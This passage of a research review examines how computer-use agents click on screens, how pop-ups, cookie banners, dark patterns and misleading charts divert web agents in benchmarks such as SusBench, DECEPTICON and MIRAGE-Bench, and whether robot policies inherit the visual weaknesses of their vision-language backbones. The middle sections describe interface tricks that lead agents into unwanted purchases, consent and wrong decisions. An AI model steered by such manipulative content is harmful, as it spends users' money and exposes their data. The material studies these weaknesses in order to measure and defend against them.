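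Cropping can lower accuracy on ordinary screens. In *AdaGround* (2026), it raised accuracy by 8.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but lowered it by 3.5 on ScreenSpot-v2. In the same experiment, enlarging the whole screen to four times its area changed accuracy by less than a point on either test and more than doubled the image tokens on ScreenSpot-Pro. So much of the benefit of cropping seems to come from removing other places the model might have clicked. Removing parts of the screen also causes errors, since a crop can cut away the heading that tells two identical buttons apart, or the target itself. Anthropic found no consistent gain from splitting a screenshot into tiles and sending them all, perhaps because every wrong candidate is still there. Drawing a coordinate grid over the screenshot didn't help reliably either. AdaGround's own method zooms in on about 92% of ScreenSpot-v2 items but keeps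 the new answer only about 60% of the time, which brings accuracy back level with a single look at the whole screen.

Anthropic's zoom function works a little differently from the crop in the example. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* guide explains that the function returns a region at full resolution, but the model must still give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. The model can zoom in to read a blurred label, but it then has to find that label again in the lower-resolution screenshot.

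### Numbered marks and accessibility trees

With numbered marks, the model doesn't have to give coordinates. Software finds elements using a separate detection model or the application's own metadata, and draws a numbered box around each one. The model answers "17", and the software clicks the middle of box 17. The model can no longer miss by 5 pixels, but it can choose the wrong number, and it can't choose anything the software failed to mark. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues warn in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering six platforms, that marks can clutter the picture and draw the agent towards irrelevant elements.

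There is little evidence on whether marks help. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that agents generally needed fewer steps with them. In *ProjGuard* (2026), two models completed slightly fewer tasks with marks than with plain screenshots (56.4% versus 59.0% for GPT-5.2, and 56.4% versus 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.5).

The accessibility tree often includes the exact position of each control, so the agent doesn't have to locate it visually. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) found that agents generally did better on healthcare administrative tasks with the tree than with screenshots alone, but it adds that real deployments often lack a tree. *OSWorld-Human* found that generating the tree and feeding it to the model sharply increased the time per task in most applications, especially in LibreOffice, which has many controls, and could add thousands of tokens to every step. *Tactile* (2026) notes that real applications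 often expose incomplete, stale or misleading trees. It proposes trying the tree first, then text recognised on the screen, and using the model's vision only when both fail.

Neither marks nor accessibility trees help much when an application draws its own canvas. The accessibility tree may list a slide editor's drawing area or an open photograph as a single rectangle, with no entry for the arrow or the face inside it. Shen and colleagues expect agents that depend on such metadata to do well on labelled forms and fail on diagrams and images, though they didn't measure this. Marks based on the tree miss the same objects, and a single numbered mark can't describe a drag along a curve or a gap between two letters. Marks and trees therefore help most with buttons and form fields, which the best models already hit fairly reliably.

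Anthropic suggests using the keyboard for very small targets. An agent inserting text in the middle of a sentence could click on a nearby word, which Claude Fable 5 hits nine times in ten, and move the text cursor with the arrow keys. It would then have to check where the cursor, a line one or two pixels wide, had ended up. Pillai and colleagues found that models often cannot tell from the screen which key someone has just pressed.

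## Do pop-ups, cookie banners, advertisements and dark patterns mislead web agents?

An agent that clicks accurately can still choose the wrong thing to click. On a shopping site, a newsletter pop-up may cover the product, advertisements may sit among the search results, and the basket may already contain insurance at the checkout. Some of these are dark patterns, interface designs that steer users towards a choice they would not otherwise make. Companies aim them at people, but an agent shopping for someone sees the same pages. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which the US Federal Trade Commission and partner agencies found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

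Pop-ups, cookie banners, advertisements and dark patterns can lead an agent off its task in three ways. The agent may not see the relevant text or option. It may mistake one thing for another, such as an advertisement for a search result. Or it may see the options correctly but choose the more prominent or quicker one, which is a poor decision rather than a visual error.

### One cookie banner, three mistakes

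Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, built a program that detects 19 dark patterns in cookie banners and ran it on 14,000 websites. A single banner can combine several of these patterns. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a museum's opening hours and refuse optional cookies. The museum's banner has a bright "Accept all" button, a small grey "More options" link and a cross in the corner. The link opens a second screen with a "Save choices" button and switches for advertising and analytics, both already on.

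If the grey link fades into the background when the software shrinks the screenshot, the agent sees only one button and presses it. An agent that does find the link may misread the switches as off, press "Save choices" and so consent to everything. A third agent reads the whole banner correctly but presses "Accept all" anyway, because one click clears the banner covering the opening hours. The site records consent in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the agent, before it clicks, what the banner shows and whether the switches are on.

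Singh and colleagues count a close button next to an accept button as a dark pattern because users can't tell whether closing the banner means yes or no. An agent can't tell either, however well it sees. Their program also flags banners that place extra cookies after the user has refused them. On such a site, an agent could correctly refuse the cookies and the user would still get them.

### Seeing more and still following the pop-up

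*Caution for the Environment* (2024), an early study, had already found that better perception didn't reliably keep agents on task. Ma, Wang and colleagues made 1,198 screenshots in which something irrelevant competed with the user's goal. In 662, the distraction was a pop-up box on a shopping site. The others had a fake entry among search results, an invented product among recommendations, or chat messages suggesting a different action. The team counted an action as gold if it served the user's goal, distracted if it followed the irrelevant content, and invalid if it matched nothing available on the screen. For a pop-up, the gold action was to decline or close it.

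The study tested ten models, all now obsolete. With only the screenshot, GPT-4o chose the correct action in 86.6% of the pop-up cases and followed the pop-up in 6.5%. The researchers then added a written list of the available actions to make perception easier, without marking which were good. GPT-4o's invalid actions nearly disappeared, but it followed the pop-up more often (26.0%) and chose the correct action less often (73.0%). GPT-4V, an older model, improved from 67.4% correct to 83.3%, though it also followed the pop-up more often, rising from 6.6% to 16.3%. Qwen-VL-plus, a weaker model, produced more valid actions, but almost all of the increase came from following the pop-up, which rose from 27.1% to 77.5%.

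The list of actions sometimes helped. On search pages, it cut GLM-4V's distracted actions from 36.4% to 3.2%, but GPT-4o's rose from 2.4% to 15.2%. A model whose list included "No thanks" is very unlikely to have missed that option, so many of the remaining distracted actions were probably bad choices rather than visual errors. The list may have caused some of those choices, because it presented the pop-up's suggestion in the same way as every other action.

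### Agents compared with shoppers

People fall for dark patterns too, so an agent's failure rate is hard to interpret without a human rate on the same pages. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) measured both on live websites. For each page, a researcher chose a suitable dark pattern, a language model wrote the code for it, and a researcher checked and revised it until it looked and worked like part of the site. A browser extension then inserted the pattern whenever the page loaded and recorded the user's response. The benchmark has 123 inserted patterns on 55 sites, including Amazon, Starbucks and UPS, and 313 tasks that each lead through a page with a pattern.

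The 29 human participants had a median age of 25, and all shopped online at least weekly. They believed they were taking part in a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 of them thought the inserted patterns belonged to the sites. Two of the five agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used only screenshots. The other three used Browser Use, an open-source agent program that also gives the model a list of elements extracted from the page's code.

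| Pattern avoided (%) | People | Browser Use, GPT-5 | Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI agent (GPT-4o) | Anthropic agent (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False hierarchy (unwanted option more prominent) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Fake social proof (invented popularity) | 90.9 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
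| Forced action (such as a seemingly required app) | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| Confirm shaming (refusal worded to cause guilt) | 85.3 | 93.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 82.9 | 97.1 |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Disguised advertisement (looks like part of the page) | 60.0 | 69.0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Trick wording (such as double negatives) | 46.7 | 42.9 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 44.1 | 34.1 |
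| Preselection (extra already chosen) | 44.1 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 18.8 |
| Hidden information (such as a fee behind a link) | 17.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 | 9.4 |
| **Overall** | 67.5 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 62.4 |

Overall, the agents did about as well as these shoppers. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between any agent and the shoppers on any single pattern, but with only about 35 tasks per pattern, they could easily have missed a real difference. All five agents avoided preselected extras less often than the shoppers did.

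False hierarchy, where both buttons are in view but one stands out, is the clearest test of whether agents just take the prominent option, and they almost never did. Agents did worst when avoiding the pattern took an extra step they hadn't been asked to take, such as unticking a box or opening a link to see a fee. The results don't show whether an agent overlooked the ticked box or saw it and left it alone. One sample task, a pizza order, includes the instruction to keep all other options as default, so an agent that left a preselected extra in such an order would arguably be following instructions. Trick wording is mostly a language problem, because an agent can read every word correctly and still misunderstand the meaning.

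Pop-ups and disguised advertisements come closest to testing vision. The screenshot-only agents did worse than Browser Use on pop-ups. A pop-up on the UPS site had a faint close button in the corner that was easy to overlook in a plain screenshot, but Browser Use drew a box around it. The screenshot-only agents did better on disguised advertisements. On the Starbucks site, Browser Use drew a box around a fake checkout button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. The team thinks this led the model to take the button for a real one, while the screenshot-only agents saw the button and its label together.

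The OpenAI agent often stopped to ask for permission, and the researchers' software automatically answered yes. A person might have said no, so the agent's score probably understates how well it would do with an attentive user.

### Why other tests find agents worse than people

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found a much larger gap between agents and people. Its benchmark has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, dark patterns succeeded in 70.8% of attempts against GPT-5 and 31.0% against people. The most resistant agent was OpenAI's o3 running in Browser Use, against which they succeeded in 59.6% of attempts. On the saved real sites, the success rate ranged from 55.0% to 71.4% across agents, compared with 33.4% for people.

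When the team ran the generated tasks without the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, and none took the unwanted action. The tasks were therefore easy for the agents, and the patterns caused the failures.

Obstruction, which puts barriers in the way of what the user wants, worked on agents in 86% to 100% of attempts and on people in 44%. Social proof worked on agents in 60% to 94% of attempts and on people in 18%, although SusBench's agents had avoided it over 90% of the time. Part of the gap may exist because, when building the generated sites, Cuvin and colleagues had an agent try each task and used its results to make the dark pattern harder to avoid, but didn't do the same with people. This biases the comparison against agents and makes the pages more like a deliberate attack than an ordinary shop's pages would be. It can't explain the gap on the saved sites,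 but agents also helped to find those, and the 100 examples aren't a random sample of the web.

People had no clear advantage over agents on "sneaking" patterns, such as premium delivery that is already selected. They fell for 54.5% of these patterns, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5 and 50.0% for o3. In both benchmarks, people and agents often miss preselected extras.

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, four mock websites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) on which researchers can turn 14 dark patterns on and off. When faced with one dark pattern at a time, six agents running on three models from 2024 and 2025 fell for it 41% of the time on average. Some patterns that failed against an agent on their own worked when combined with others. Prompts with step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular pattern protected agents best, but they reduced susceptibility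 by only about 32% on average, and a user would have to know in advance which pattern to expect.

### Do stronger models resist better?

In TrickyArena, the agents that completed the most tasks were also the most vulnerable to dark patterns, perhaps partly because weaker agents often fail before a pattern can take effect. One pattern adds a warranty to the basket and succeeds if the agent completes the checkout without removing it. An agent that gets stuck searching for the product avoids the warranty only because it never reaches the checkout. The 2024 study has a similar effect, since models that produced many invalid actions had fewer chances to produce distracted ones.

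SusBench reduces this problem by leaving out runs in which the agent didn't respond to the pattern. Its best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5, also had the newest model, but the agents' results differed so little that this is weak evidence that newer models do better.

Cuvin and colleagues report that dark patterns become more effective as models get larger and reason more, but their comparison of four models on the same agent program shows no clear trend. GPT-5 fell for fewer patterns than the older GPT-4o (70.8% against 78.5%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for slightly more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.6% against 74.0%). So greater capability doesn't reliably protect agents, but the evidence that it makes them more vulnerable is mixed. None of these tests includes a model from 2026, so they don't show how today's strongest agents would do.

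### Interruptions without a motive

Ordinary computer events, not just advertisements, interfere with agents. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of disruption to each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, producing 3,321 disrupted tasks. Five change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different screen resolution, marks left by a screensaver, subtitles, and overlapping windows from several applications. Two imitate accidents, a stray click and a minimised window. The last two are a lost network connection and a request to log in.

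Sun and colleagues report that even minor disruptions could substantially reduce success. To see why, they examined runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate software. It sometimes clicked on a pop-up although the button it needed was fully visible, which suggests distraction more than a failure to see the button. With several applications open, it acted in the wrong window. When the resolution changed, its clicks missed their targets, which can result from errors in converting coordinates as well as from errors in vision.

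Unexpected events also confused the agent. When a stray click opened a menu, the agent turned its attention to the menu instead of finishing the file it was creating. When its window disappeared, the agent assumed that its previous action had closed the window. Without a network connection, it kept trying to use pages that couldn't load. These are selected examples from one small model, so they show how such failures happen but not how common each one is in stronger agents.

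### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead an agent even when it contains nothing to click. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (October 2026), Li, Han and colleagues gave agents office tasks in which the right action depends on a chart. The agent opens a dashboard, reads the chart, chooses an option on a form and submits it. For example, it might have to send the region with the highest value to priority review. Each task comes with either an honest chart or a misleading one, which might have a cut-off axis that exaggerates a small difference. Agents can still work out the correct answer from the misleading chart.

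Both versions of each task have the same goal, page layout, available actions and scoring, which separates the effect of the chart from the difficulty of the task. On average, 13 models completed 77.4% of the 140 tasks with honest charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. Because the agents failed more than a fifth of the tasks even with honest charts, not all the failures with misleading charts can be attributed to the charts.

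In about 38% of the pairs, the agent succeeded only with the honest chart, and in under 4% it succeeded only with the misleading one. An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next by chance, but chance should produce both kinds of reversal about equally often.

| Model | Completed, honest chart (%) | Completed, misleading chart (%) | Share of tasks solved with the honest chart that failed with the misleading one (%) |
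| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0 | 54.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 51.4 | 41.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9 | 48.6 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 36.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4 | 28.6 | 63.6 |
| Average of all 13 models | 77.4 | 43.2 | 48.9 |

These models are much newer than those in the dark pattern studies, and the best of them still failed two in five of the tasks it could otherwise do. A model's score with honest charts poorly predicted how well it resisted misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score with honest charts but did no better with misleading ones than Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 with honest charts but failed far fewer of those tasks when the charts were misleading, so newer models can improve at this.

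Most of the errors matched the false impression given by the misleading chart. Each form had a correct option, one that fitted the false impression, and an irrelevant one. Of the 689 failures that appeared only with the misleading chart, 616 ended in the option that fitted the false impression, 25 in the irrelevant one and 48 in a timeout. The agents had evidently used some information from the chart, but these counts don't show whether they overlooked the axis labels or read them and didn't use them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, then listed surface water at 41.2% and groundwater at 29.8%, and corrected its choice before submitting. It could read the figures but hadn't used them properly when it first chose.

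Li and colleagues added a general warning about misleading charts to the prompts of six models, which raised their average success only from 40.8% to 45.6%. With longer instructions for checking charts, GPT-5.4 completed 20 tasks it had failed without them, but failed 17 it had completed. Misleading charts also fool people, and the study didn't compare the agents with human readers, so it doesn't show that a person would make better choices in the same office work.

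### Does an accessibility tree protect an agent?

An accessibility tree represents a huge bright button and a tiny grey link as similar lines of text, which might make an agent less likely to follow whatever stands out. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues inserted advertisements, surveys and notifications into accessibility trees and asked 13 models for their next action. Most interacted wrongly with the pop-up in at most 2% of cases, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15%. Another model, o4-mini, judged the answers. It agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark, so the smaller differences may not be real.

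Zhang and colleagues contrast these low rates with earlier results for agents that use screenshots, including those of Ma and colleagues. However, they didn't test the same pop-ups as images, and the 2024 study gives evidence that text input isn't protective in itself. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B, which can't process images, followed the pop-up in 54.3% of cases when it chose from a written list of actions. In MIRAGE-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B, a text model of about the same size, never followed the pop-up. The wording of the pop-ups and the way the agent receives its options seem to matter at least as much as whether it receives the page as text or as a screenshot.

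TrickyArena gives a more direct comparison, because Ersoy and colleagues ran the same agents with and without vision. With vision, most completed fewer tasks and fell for more dark patterns, so the extra failures can't be a side effect of getting further through the task. SusBench's results are less favourable to text. The agents given page elements did well on pop-ups, but two of the three did worse than people on disguised advertisements, and all three did badly on preselected extras.

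For the museum's cookie banner, a good accessibility tree would list the grey "More options" link and give the state of each switch, so an agent would be less likely to overlook the link or mistake a switch that is on for one that is off. The agent could still press "Accept all" to save time. The tree would also help little with a misleading chart displayed as an image. Li and colleagues' agents failed even though they received a text summary of the page's state with each screenshot.

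### What happened to the user's task

In these tests, agents kept extras that the user hadn't requested, clicked on advertisements and submitted wrong decisions. They also often failed to complete the task. GPT-5 completed all of DECEPTICON's generated tasks when there were no dark patterns, but only 26.2% when there were. It took the unwanted action in 70.8% of attempts, so in at least 44.6% it must have done so without completing the task. People completed 81.0% of tasks and took the unwanted action in 31.0% of attempts, so in at least 12% they did both.

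There is less evidence about consent. TrickyArena's 41% average combines privacy choices, such as a cookie pop-up, with purchases, such as the added warranty, so it isn't a rate of accepting cookies. Singh and colleagues didn't study agents, but they found that sites that made consent hard to withdraw set 25% more cookies on average. An agent's careless click would presumably expose its user to the same tracking, though none of these studies followed a user's data after such a click.

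Financial losses are also unproven so far. The purchases in DECEPTICON and TrickyArena took place on mock or saved sites, and many of SusBench's tasks on live shops stop at the basket. The failure rates apply to tasks in which researchers had included a dark pattern, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of shopping trips go wrong. In real use, the cost would also depend on whether the user checks the basket before paying.

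## Do robots inherit the visual weaknesses of the models they are built on?

A VLA processes images with a VLM, usually an existing one, so it might inherit the VLM's visual weaknesses. Experiments support this less than one might expect. Robot policies do fail when their view of a scene changes slightly, but much of that weakness seems to come from the movement demonstrations they were trained on. Almost all the evidence comes from simulated robots.

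### How a VLM becomes a robot policy

Developers build a robot model by taking a VLM pretrained on pictures and text from the web, called the backbone, and adding a way to output movements. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, outputs movements as tokens, much as a VLM outputs words. Other designs add a separate network called an action expert. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes several ways of connecting the two networks. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the action expert uses the backbone's tokens at every layer. It starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements, a method called flow matching.

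The developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movement that the demonstrator made. In one simple version, the penalty for each example is

loss = ‖a − â‖² + BCE(g, ĝ),

where *a* is the predicted movement of the hand and *â* the demonstrated one. The second term, a binary cross-entropy, penalises the model for opening the gripper when the demonstrator closed it, or the reverse. Nothing in this formula requires the policy to find the cup by looking. If the cup stood in nearly the same place in every demonstration, a policy that always reaches for that place also gets a low penalty.

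### The argument for inheritance

The claim that robots inherit visual weaknesses rests on three premises:

1. The backbone has a blind spot, meaning some visible detail that it doesn't register.
2. Fine-tuning on demonstrations leaves the blind spot in place.
3. The robot's task depends on the detail that the blind spot hides.

In the tangled-line task in *BabyVision*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched lines at a crossing. If a robot's backbone had the same weakness and the demonstrations didn't correct it, the robot could fail when it has to unplug one of several crossed cables. The same weakness could go unnoticed in a robot that puts cups on a shelf.

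The backbones very likely have blind spots, since even frontier models do and most backbones are far smaller. The other two premises need testing. The most direct test would take a backbone with a known blind spot and compare the finished robot's performance on two sets of tasks that differ only in whether they depend on the detail the backbone misses. None of the experiments below made this comparison, but several provide evidence about part of the argument.

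### Do better VLMs make better robots?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, added the same small action output to nine open VLMs, increasing their parameter counts by less than 1%, and trained them on the same robot data. Each resulting policy received an instruction and one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. It received no data on the arm's position, so it had to locate both the arm and the objects from the image.

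The team tested the policies in three simulators. In Calvin, a policy attempts up to five tasks in a row in a scene it hasn't trained in. SimplerEnv has four pick-and-place tasks, and the policies trained for them on recordings of real robots. LIBERO-Long has ten longer tasks with various objects. The table shows six of the nine backbones.

| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv (% success) | LIBERO-Long (% success) |
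| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |

On Calvin, VLMs that were better at answering questions about images also made better robots. On the other two simulators, Zhang and colleagues found no apparent relation. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv. (The text puts it first on LIBERO-Long as well, but the results table has Qwen3VL-2B slightly ahead.)

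The exact ranking means little because each policy had only 96 trials on SimplerEnv, and the team reported the best result from several checkpoints and settings. Six of the nine backbones belong to the Qwen family, and the measure of general ability for the other three came from different tests. The results do show that a general score is a poor guide to how well a policy controls a robot. Whether a particular blind spot carries over to the robot remains unclear, because an average over many kinds of question can hide a weakness that matters for controlling a gripper.

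Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the backbone's skills before turning it into a robot policy. Training Qwen2.5VL-3B to point at places in an image improved its pointing by about 20%. Other datasets improved its spatial judgement by about 15% and its answers about robot recordings by 60%. Yet the robots built on these improved VLMs all did slightly worse than the robot built on the original. Using a larger model from the same family that had been trained to generate depth maps did no better. The team ran this experiment on Calvin, the one simulator where question-answering ability had correlated with better control. Since improving these skills didn't help the robots, weaknesses in them may not do much harm either.

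Starting from a pretrained VLM still matters, because policies trained only on robot data did very poorly on Calvin and SimplerEnv. The vision encoder needed the most adjustment. Freezing it during robot training lowered the Calvin score of Qwen2.5VL-7B from 4.06 to 2.82, well below the 3.86 of the 3B version with every part trainable. PaliGemma-1 fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings, which convert the instruction into numbers, made almost no difference.

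Zhang and colleagues tested whether robot policies fail in simulation because VLMs trained mostly on photographs handle simulated graphics badly. They first trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict movements from real robot footage, then built a policy on it and kept the vision encoder frozen. In the SimplerEnv simulator, the policy succeeded in 27.6% of trials without the extra training, 28.0% when only the language model had received it, and 45.7% when the encoder had received it too. Since the footage was real, the encoder must have learned something other than how simulated objects look. The team concludes that describing a picture and controlling an arm require different visual information.

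When robot training also updated the encoder, as it normally does, the same extra training raised success only from 56.3% to 59.4%, about three more successes in 96 trials. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to teach the encoder most of what the extra training does. That weakens the premise that fine-tuning leaves the backbone's vision unchanged, although a particular blind spot could still remain.

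### Small changes that break a trained policy

A robot that performs well in familiar conditions can fail after a small change. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO's simulated tasks while varying one of seven things: the scene camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) later tested six newer systems with the same changes. Despite the benchmark's name, these tests used LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks, not industrial ones.

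| Success in simulation (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | Average of six newer systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 97.4 |
| Scene camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 58.3 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 60.4 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 84.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 95.4 |
| Table and background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 87.8 |
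| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 82.5 |
| Objects moved or added | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 80.0 |

The newer systems averaged 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under changes to the robot, but 95.42% under changes in lighting. The robot changes in LIBERO-Plus alter the arm's starting pose, although Wang and colleagues describe them as changes of appearance or embodiment. Two of the six systems are world-action models rather than VLAs, which means they also learn to predict video or how a scene will change. Leaving them out lowers the camera and robot averages by a percentage point or less. Individual systems ranged from 40% to 73% under camera changes, but only three of the six results met the team's own standard for a faithful reproduction, so the averages are more reliable than the ranking.

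A new camera position is harder than dim light because it changes where everything appears in the picture. In a darker image, the cup is still in the same part of the frame, so the same movement still reaches it. After someone moves the camera, the cup appears elsewhere although neither it nor the arm has moved. A policy that finds the cup can still reach for the wrong place, because it learned to convert positions in the picture into movements for one camera. Some failures in this row are therefore not natural visual failures and are closer to the wrong coordinate scales that make computer-use agents miss their targets.

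A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a good deal when the scene camera is moved, because the wrist view stays the same. In this test, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks with its wrist camera but only 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks using the wrist view.

### Hardware faults and changes in combination

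In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO's tasks fixed and changed the simulated robot's hardware in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. Across eight models, 93.2% of runs succeeded on the normal setup. The success rate fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe. At the middle level, moving the scene camera to a new mount lowered success the most, to 44.8%.

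Some of these faults don't change the images. In one, the arm carries out every command in a slightly rotated direction, as if the camera and arm were badly calibrated. Averaged over all levels of this fault, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 96.6% to 67.3%, but X-VLA's fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. X-VLA outputs the pose the hand should reach, which may let it keep correcting an error that would build up in a policy that outputs small movements. But X-VLA succeeded in only 29.5% of runs when the scene camera moved. A recording of an arm missing a cup doesn't show whether the policy got the cup's position wrong or the arm didn't follow its command.

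In a real workplace, several of these conditions would change together. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested whether results for single changes predict results for combined changes. They assigned each of 400 simulated starting situations a specific change in camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, arm response and wording. Each of six policies ran every situation with one change at a time and then with all six at once.

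The averages hid many reversals between the single and combined tests. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six single tests but failed the combined one in 54 situations. In another 55, it failed at least one single test but passed the combined one. These reversals made up 27% of the situations but nearly cancelled out in the average. The largest share of reversals for any policy was 34.5%, and the share reached 29.0% even where the average showed no clear effect. At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed the combined test in 52 situations, and in 39 of those it had passed with each change on its own.

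Chance may explain some of the reversals in policies that generate movements with random sampling, such as VLA-JEPA. Repeating the runs gave similar rates, but this doesn't rule out chance, because random reversals would also recur at similar rates. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't use random sampling, so its reversals need another explanation. A simple blind spot should keep causing failures when other things change too, so it doesn't explain the 55 recoveries well. One change may have offset another, for instance if a new starting pose brought the hand nearer to the object.

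### Looking or replaying?

A policy may also fail because it has learned to move to a fixed location instead of to an object. Grant and colleagues describe a simulated robot that reliably put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. The encoder may have registered the basket's new position without the rest of the policy using it.

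Other results in simulation support this explanation. Fei and colleagues found that extra objects on the table barely affected five of the models they tested, but that moving the target caused a significant drop in performance. When they changed some instructions to name another object in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task. Wang and colleagues point out that standard tests encourage such habits because they repeat the same layouts and use few forms of instruction.

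Grant and colleagues looked for the replayed movement inside the network. They recorded the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, while a policy carried out one task. Then they ran the policy on a different task in a different scene and, at every step, replaced the activations in two late layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. The arm might look for the soup in the new scene if those activations represented "go to the soup", but it would repeat the old path if they represented a path through space.

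The π0.5 policy reproduced the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the current task only 2.6% of the time. To score the path, the team measured whether the movement at each step was more similar to those of the recorded task or those of the current one, leaving out near ties. Near ties were rare for π0.5 but made up 60% of the steps for X-VLA, so X-VLA's score of 99.8% is less informative. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

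The 99.6% is weaker evidence of replaying than it seems, because the replacement happened near the end of the action expert's 18 layers, where the policy has presumably almost finished working out its movement. By then, even a policy that had located the soup from the image would need to represent where the hand should go. Replacing that representation at every step leaves the new scene little chance to influence the result. The experiment shows that the late layers represent positions in space, but not that the policy ignored the scene when it computed them.

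In a test on a real UR10e arm, researchers inserted activations recorded during one task into the robot's policy while requesting another. The arm carried out the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the inserted activations. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs and closed on empty air or whatever block was there. Without them, the same policy went to the object's new position. So this policy did use its camera to find a moved object, at least on the few tabletop tasks the researchers tested.

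Blind replay can't explain the simulation results either, because success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera. Cui and colleagues found that completely corrupting the arm's reported position had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT in one group of tasks, which suggests that the model tracks its hand by sight. The evidence fits a policy that uses vision to choose and guide its movements but relies too heavily on the positions and viewpoints in its demonstrations.

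### Adapting to a new camera

If the problem is a mismatch with a new viewpoint, a small correction might be enough to fix it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tested this on π0.5 in simulation. They left the trained policy alone and applied one correction to all its visual tokens:

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β.

Here *F* holds the tokens, each a list of 2,048 numbers. The correction multiplies each position in the list by one learned value and adds another, so it has about 4,000 learned values. Training on one demonstration per task raised the success rate at new camera positions from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million values inside the encoder raised it to 90.8%, about the same as adjusting 467 million across the whole model.

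This is good evidence that a blind spot isn't the main cause of these failures. The correction treats every token alike, so it can't restore a detail that the encoder discarded. In the tasks that the robot could now complete, the tokens must already have contained most of the information it needed, though some may have come from the wrist camera. But the method needs a new demonstration for each task in the changed conditions, which a robot won't have if someone bumps its camera overnight.

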